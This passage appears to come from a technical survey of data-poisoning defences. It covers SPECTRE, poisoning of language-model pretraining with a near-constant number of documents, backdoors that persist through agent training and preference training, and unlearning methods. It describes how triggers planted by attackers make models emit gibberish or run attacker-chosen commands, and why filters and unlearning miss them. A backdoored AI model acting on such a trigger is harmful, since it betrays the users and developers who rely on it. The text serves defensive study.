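Natural variation can still hide the poison, as Diakonikolas and colleagues had warned for Sever. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that in most of the attacks they tried, the poison lay in a direction where clean representations vary little, so searching along the direction of greatest variance missed it.

They rescale the data so that the clean representations have the same variance in every direction. To do this, they estimate the covariance of the clean representations from the corrupted data, using a filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues. SPECTRE first projects the representations onto a smaller number of directions, then rescales them and ranks the examples by the quantum entropy score that did so well in Anderson and Phillips's tests. It removes 1.5 times as many examples as are expected to be poisoned, and the user retrains the network on the rest.

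The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 test images that received the attacker's label. In the split version of the pixel attack, each poisoned training image carries one of three marks and the test images carry all three.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
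| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, split | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures made matters worse because it discarded clean images and kept the poisoned ones. With 250, its results were also much worse than most of those Tran and colleagues reported for the same number, so its success depends heavily on the trigger and the pair of labels.

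Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from its robust covariance estimate. When Hayase and colleagues tested the split attack with 125 poisoned images, the entropy score found none of them without rescaling, 37 after rescaling with the ordinary covariance, and 123 after rescaling with the robust covariance.

No theorem explains these results. The covariance guarantee needs a sample of order d²/ε², which is 6.7 billion for 4,096 coordinates and ε = 0.05, but each label had only about 5,000 examples. SPECTRE therefore projects the data onto fewer directions first, but even 20 directions would require 160,000 examples, and the best number of directions was sometimes above 80. Hayase and colleagues choose the number that gives the highest average score after rescaling. They identify the attacked label in the same way, and were right in every test where the attack had worked at least a third of the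 time. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved, in a simplified setting, that a training scheme built around SPECTRE prevents the model from learning a backdoor.

### Poison that looks like clean data

Both methods work only if the network's representations separate poisoned examples from clean ones, and an attacker can try to prevent this. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), each attacked label had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Spectral signatures found none of the 100 for most pairs of labels and almost half for one pair, even though it was given the label to search. It missed the rest because the representations of poisoned and clean images overlapped too much.

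SPECTRE also failed in some tests in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which attacked training sets compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE sometimes separated the poisoned data well on pictures of house numbers, but its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection.

Both methods also divide the data by label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the approach to models of program code, where every attack it examined could succeed 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned. The text used to pretrain a language model has no such labels, and the poisoned share can be thousands of times smaller.

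### 250 documents

Language models first learn to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, a stage called pretraining. Earlier experiments on poisoning this stage assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which produced 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce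 gibberish after the trigger.

They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so gibberish scores high. An increase above 50 meant noticeably broken text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

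The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the extra text made no visible difference.

A simple model suggests why clean text doesn't dilute the poison. Suppose one parameter t matters only when the trigger is present, starts at 0, and has the loss ½(t − 1)² on poisoned documents. Clean documents have zero gradient in t. If training takes one step per document with step size η, each poisoned document moves t a fraction η of the remaining distance to 1, and after k of them t = 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ. With η = 0.01, 100 documents bring t to 0.63 and 250 bring it to 0.92. The number of clean documents doesn't appear in the formula. Real networks share parameters between tasks, so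 clean training has some effect. When Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a model that operates software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number needed is therefore not always 250, but depends on the behaviour and the training method.

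Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor from pretraining can survive the later stages of training, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. With a trigger that can occur naturally in the victim's files, the success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. With an artificial trigger, it was only 10.5% for the largest model. The poisoned models scored practically the same as unpoisoned ones on ordinary benchmarks.

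The 0.1% in this experiment is 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used. But the largest model still sometimes produced the command when the share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

### A nearly perfect average gradient

For the 13-billion-parameter model, ε is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. A filter's error is of order σ√ε, or 0.0013σ, which is very small by the standards of robust gradient descent. If the gradients varied equally in all directions and the tokens were independent, sampling noise alone would put the average gradient off by σ√(d/n). With 20 tokens per parameter, that is 0.22σ, more than 170 times the error from the poison.

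The model can still have the backdoor, because the guarantee covers only the average loss on clean text. Let q be the share of clean text that contains the trigger. If the average loss is within s of its minimum, the loss on triggered text can still be of order s/q above what it should be. Suppose the model produces gibberish after the trigger, which adds 10 to the loss on those documents, and the trigger occurs in one in a million documents. The average loss then rises by 0.00001, which is too small for an ordinary evaluation to detect. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, q is zero and the guarantee doesn't limit what the model does after the trigger.

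The relevant corruption fraction is the share of documents containing the trigger that are corrupted, which is 100%. In the earlier example, ten honest children's hospitals counterbalanced the ten Byzantine machines, but here no honest document contains the trigger.

Trimming can remove poisoned gradients, but it would also remove those of many true facts. If a batch contains a thousand documents and only one is poisoned, its gradient is the only non-zero value in the coordinate t, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end removes it. But a true fact that appears in 250 documents affects the gradients in the same way as a lie that appears equally often. A rule strict enough to block the poison would therefore block many such facts, and language models are useful partly because they learn them.

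Detection by variance is unlikely to work at this scale either. With ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, Tran and colleagues' condition requires poisoned representations to be about 1,900 standard deviations away from the clean ones. A smaller gap might be enough in practice, but the theorem would not guarantee detection.

### Corrupted human preferences

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Some people will label answers carelessly, and some may do so maliciously.

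In the standard statistical model, the probability that someone prefers the first answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·v)), where v is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. This is logistic regression with v as the input, so robust gradient descent applies directly. The gradient from one comparison is v times a number between −1 and 1, and flipping the label changes that gradient by exactly the length of v.

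Suppose the average of (u·v)² over honest comparisons is at most Λ for every direction u of length 1. The gradients' variance is then also at most Λ in every direction, and with enough data a filter estimates their mean to within order √(εΛ). As long as ε is below some constant, descent ends within a distance of order

√(εΛ)/μ

of the right θ. Here μ is the smallest average of p(1 − p)(u·v)², over all directions u and all permitted θ. The bound holds for flipped labels and forged answers alike, and does not grow with the number of features.

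It weakens when people nearly always agree. For an even choice, p(1 − p) is 0.25. For a pair whose rewards differ by 5 it is 0.0066, so a comparison with an obvious answer contributes about 38 times less to μ. The bound fails completely for a trigger. If no honest comparison contains it, u·v is zero along the trigger's direction, μ is zero, and the reward for triggered answers can take any value the attacker likes. (A penalty on the size of θ would make μ positive, but it would pull that reward towards zero only as strongly as it pulls every other parameter.)

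Experiments confirm that attackers can exploit preference data. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning the comparisons used to train a reward model. A 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Souly and colleagues note that neither study measured how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

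In the 2026 agent experiment, Hu and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the preference data are clean and the model is already poisoned. They applied direct preference optimisation with a standard set of safety comparisons, and the success rate for the natural trigger fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Training on comparisons that never include the trigger does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

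### Removal when only some of the poison is known

A developer may discover after training that some data sources were corrupt. Checking a random sample of the data would identify only some of the bad examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as repairing the model using only those identified examples.

Retraining from scratch without the identified data is the gold standard for privacy, but it can fail against poisoning because the unidentified poison plants the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues added a small white mark and a false label to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and two other collections, one of them medical scans. Retraining did not remove the effect even when they had identified 80% of the poison, which left 100 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. This is consistent with Hayase and colleagues' tests, in which 125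 poisoned images were enough for a one-pixel trigger to work 63% of the time. Since the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, deleting most of them may have little effect.

Selective synaptic dampening did much better than retraining on this attack. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the identified bad examples than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, because they all use the same trigger and presumably depend on many of the same weights. But it significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. It also failed completely when Goel and colleagues instead swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, because a network needs largely the same weights to recognise a cat whether its label is right or wrong.

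*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) made dampening more resistant to outliers and reduced the average drop in accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *SAP* addresses mislabelled data by treating examples with a low loss as trustworthy and projecting the network's weights onto the directions that those examples use. Trusting low-loss examples is reasonable when the labelling is merely careless, but Sever's experiments showed that planted outliers can have a low loss too. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn from graphs, where each point passes information to its neighbours, so a bad record can also affect good ones.

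### Removal when all of the poison is known

Retraining works if the developer has identified every bad example. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning can match it, giving eight practical unlearning methods the complete set of poisoned examples. They used four kinds of attack on image classifiers and language models: making the model get one chosen example wrong, planting a backdoor, lowering accuracy in general, and a new, harmless attack that serves only as a test. None of the eight methods could undo all four kinds of attack, even with a relatively large computing budget.

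The harmless attack shows how poison can leave a trace without any visible effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues add random noise ξ to some training images and record it. After unlearning, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of each original image and take its component along ξ. If the model has no trace of the noise, these components, suitably scaled, follow a normal distribution with mean zero. A mean clearly above zero shows that a trace remains. The test needs one training run, whereas the usual tests for whether an example was in the training data can require hundreds.

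They conclude that the methods offer "limited benefit over retraining" for now. *MUBox* (2025), a later benchmark, also assumes that the developer has found all the poison, and its results vary widely with the type and setting of the attack. One of its methods no longer preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. By contrast, Van Waerebeke and colleagues point out that heuristic methods have outperformed certified ones on popular unlearning benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, since a method can score well on a benchmark that doesn't test for poison and still leave it in the model.

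### Certified unlearning without a convex loss

Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend methods with provable guarantees. Until 2025, few such methods existed for neural networks. One was a rewinding method by Mu and Klabjan, but Koloskova and colleagues note that the noise it adds grows exponentially with the largest curvature of the loss.

Their own method makes no assumption about the loss. It shortens the trained parameter vector to length C₀ if it is longer, then takes T steps on the retain set, clipping each gradient to length C₁ and adding normal noise. Two runs, one from the original model and one from a model that never saw the forget set, start at most 2C₀ apart. With step size η, each step can push them at most another 2ηC₁ apart, however irregular the loss. The noise from all T steps together has to hide the total, so the variance required per step is

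9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)²/(ρ²T)

where the unlearning budget ρ bounds the logarithm of the probability ratio and δ is the permitted failure probability. The best number of steps is C₀/(ηC₁). Once the certificate holds, ordinary training on the retain set continues without noise. A variant clips the parameters at every step instead of the gradients.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a network with 20,000 parameters, ρ = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The forget set was a random tenth of the data. The table gives the number of passes over the data that each method needed to reach a given accuracy. "Noise once" adds all the noise in a single step before ordinary training.

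| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise once | Clipped gradients | Clipped parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving is at most half, and only about a fifth at the highest accuracy, which is still far below the 92% to 93% reached by the networks in the backdoor experiments. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that full retraining may remain the best choice for anyone with enough computing power. They also tested a larger network already trained on public images, applying unlearning only to a small set of final layers. This reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining, and 60% on the harder CIFAR-100 in 32 passes instead of 34. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100.

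It is also unclear how much of the old model survives. In the run whose settings Koloskova and colleagues report, a penalty on large parameters halves every parameter at each of 30 noisy steps, leaving about a billionth of its original value. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29 per parameter, or a length of 41 over the whole network, while the clipped gradients can contribute a length of at most 0.2. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then rose above that of retraining after about one pass over the data. They attribute this gain to information retained from the original model, but given these figures, a well-scaled random starting point could explain much of it.

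Unlike guarantees about average loss, the certificate covers everything the model might do, including its behavior after a trigger. If the comparison model would have the backdoor with probability 0.1%, the unlearned model has it with probability at most e × 0.1% + δ, or about 0.27%. But this helps only if the forget set contains all the poison. Otherwise the comparison model has also trained on the remaining poison, and the backdoor can remain without violating the certificate.

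In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested directly for hidden remnants of unwanted material instead of certifying its removal. They took a model that had learned the material and trained it to match the outputs of one that had never seen it, until the two were almost indistinguishable. With a little further training on the material, the first model regained the unwanted ability much faster than the second acquired it, so matching outputs are weak evidence that a network has lost an ability.

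Lee and colleagues suppress the ability, mix random noise into the weights, and train the damaged network to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. Adding more noise removes more of the ability but requires more computation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning the ability as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The abilities removed, such as Korean and multiplication, each had a large body of training text behind them. A backdoor created by 250 documents has far less, and the developer would have to know it exists before suppressing it.
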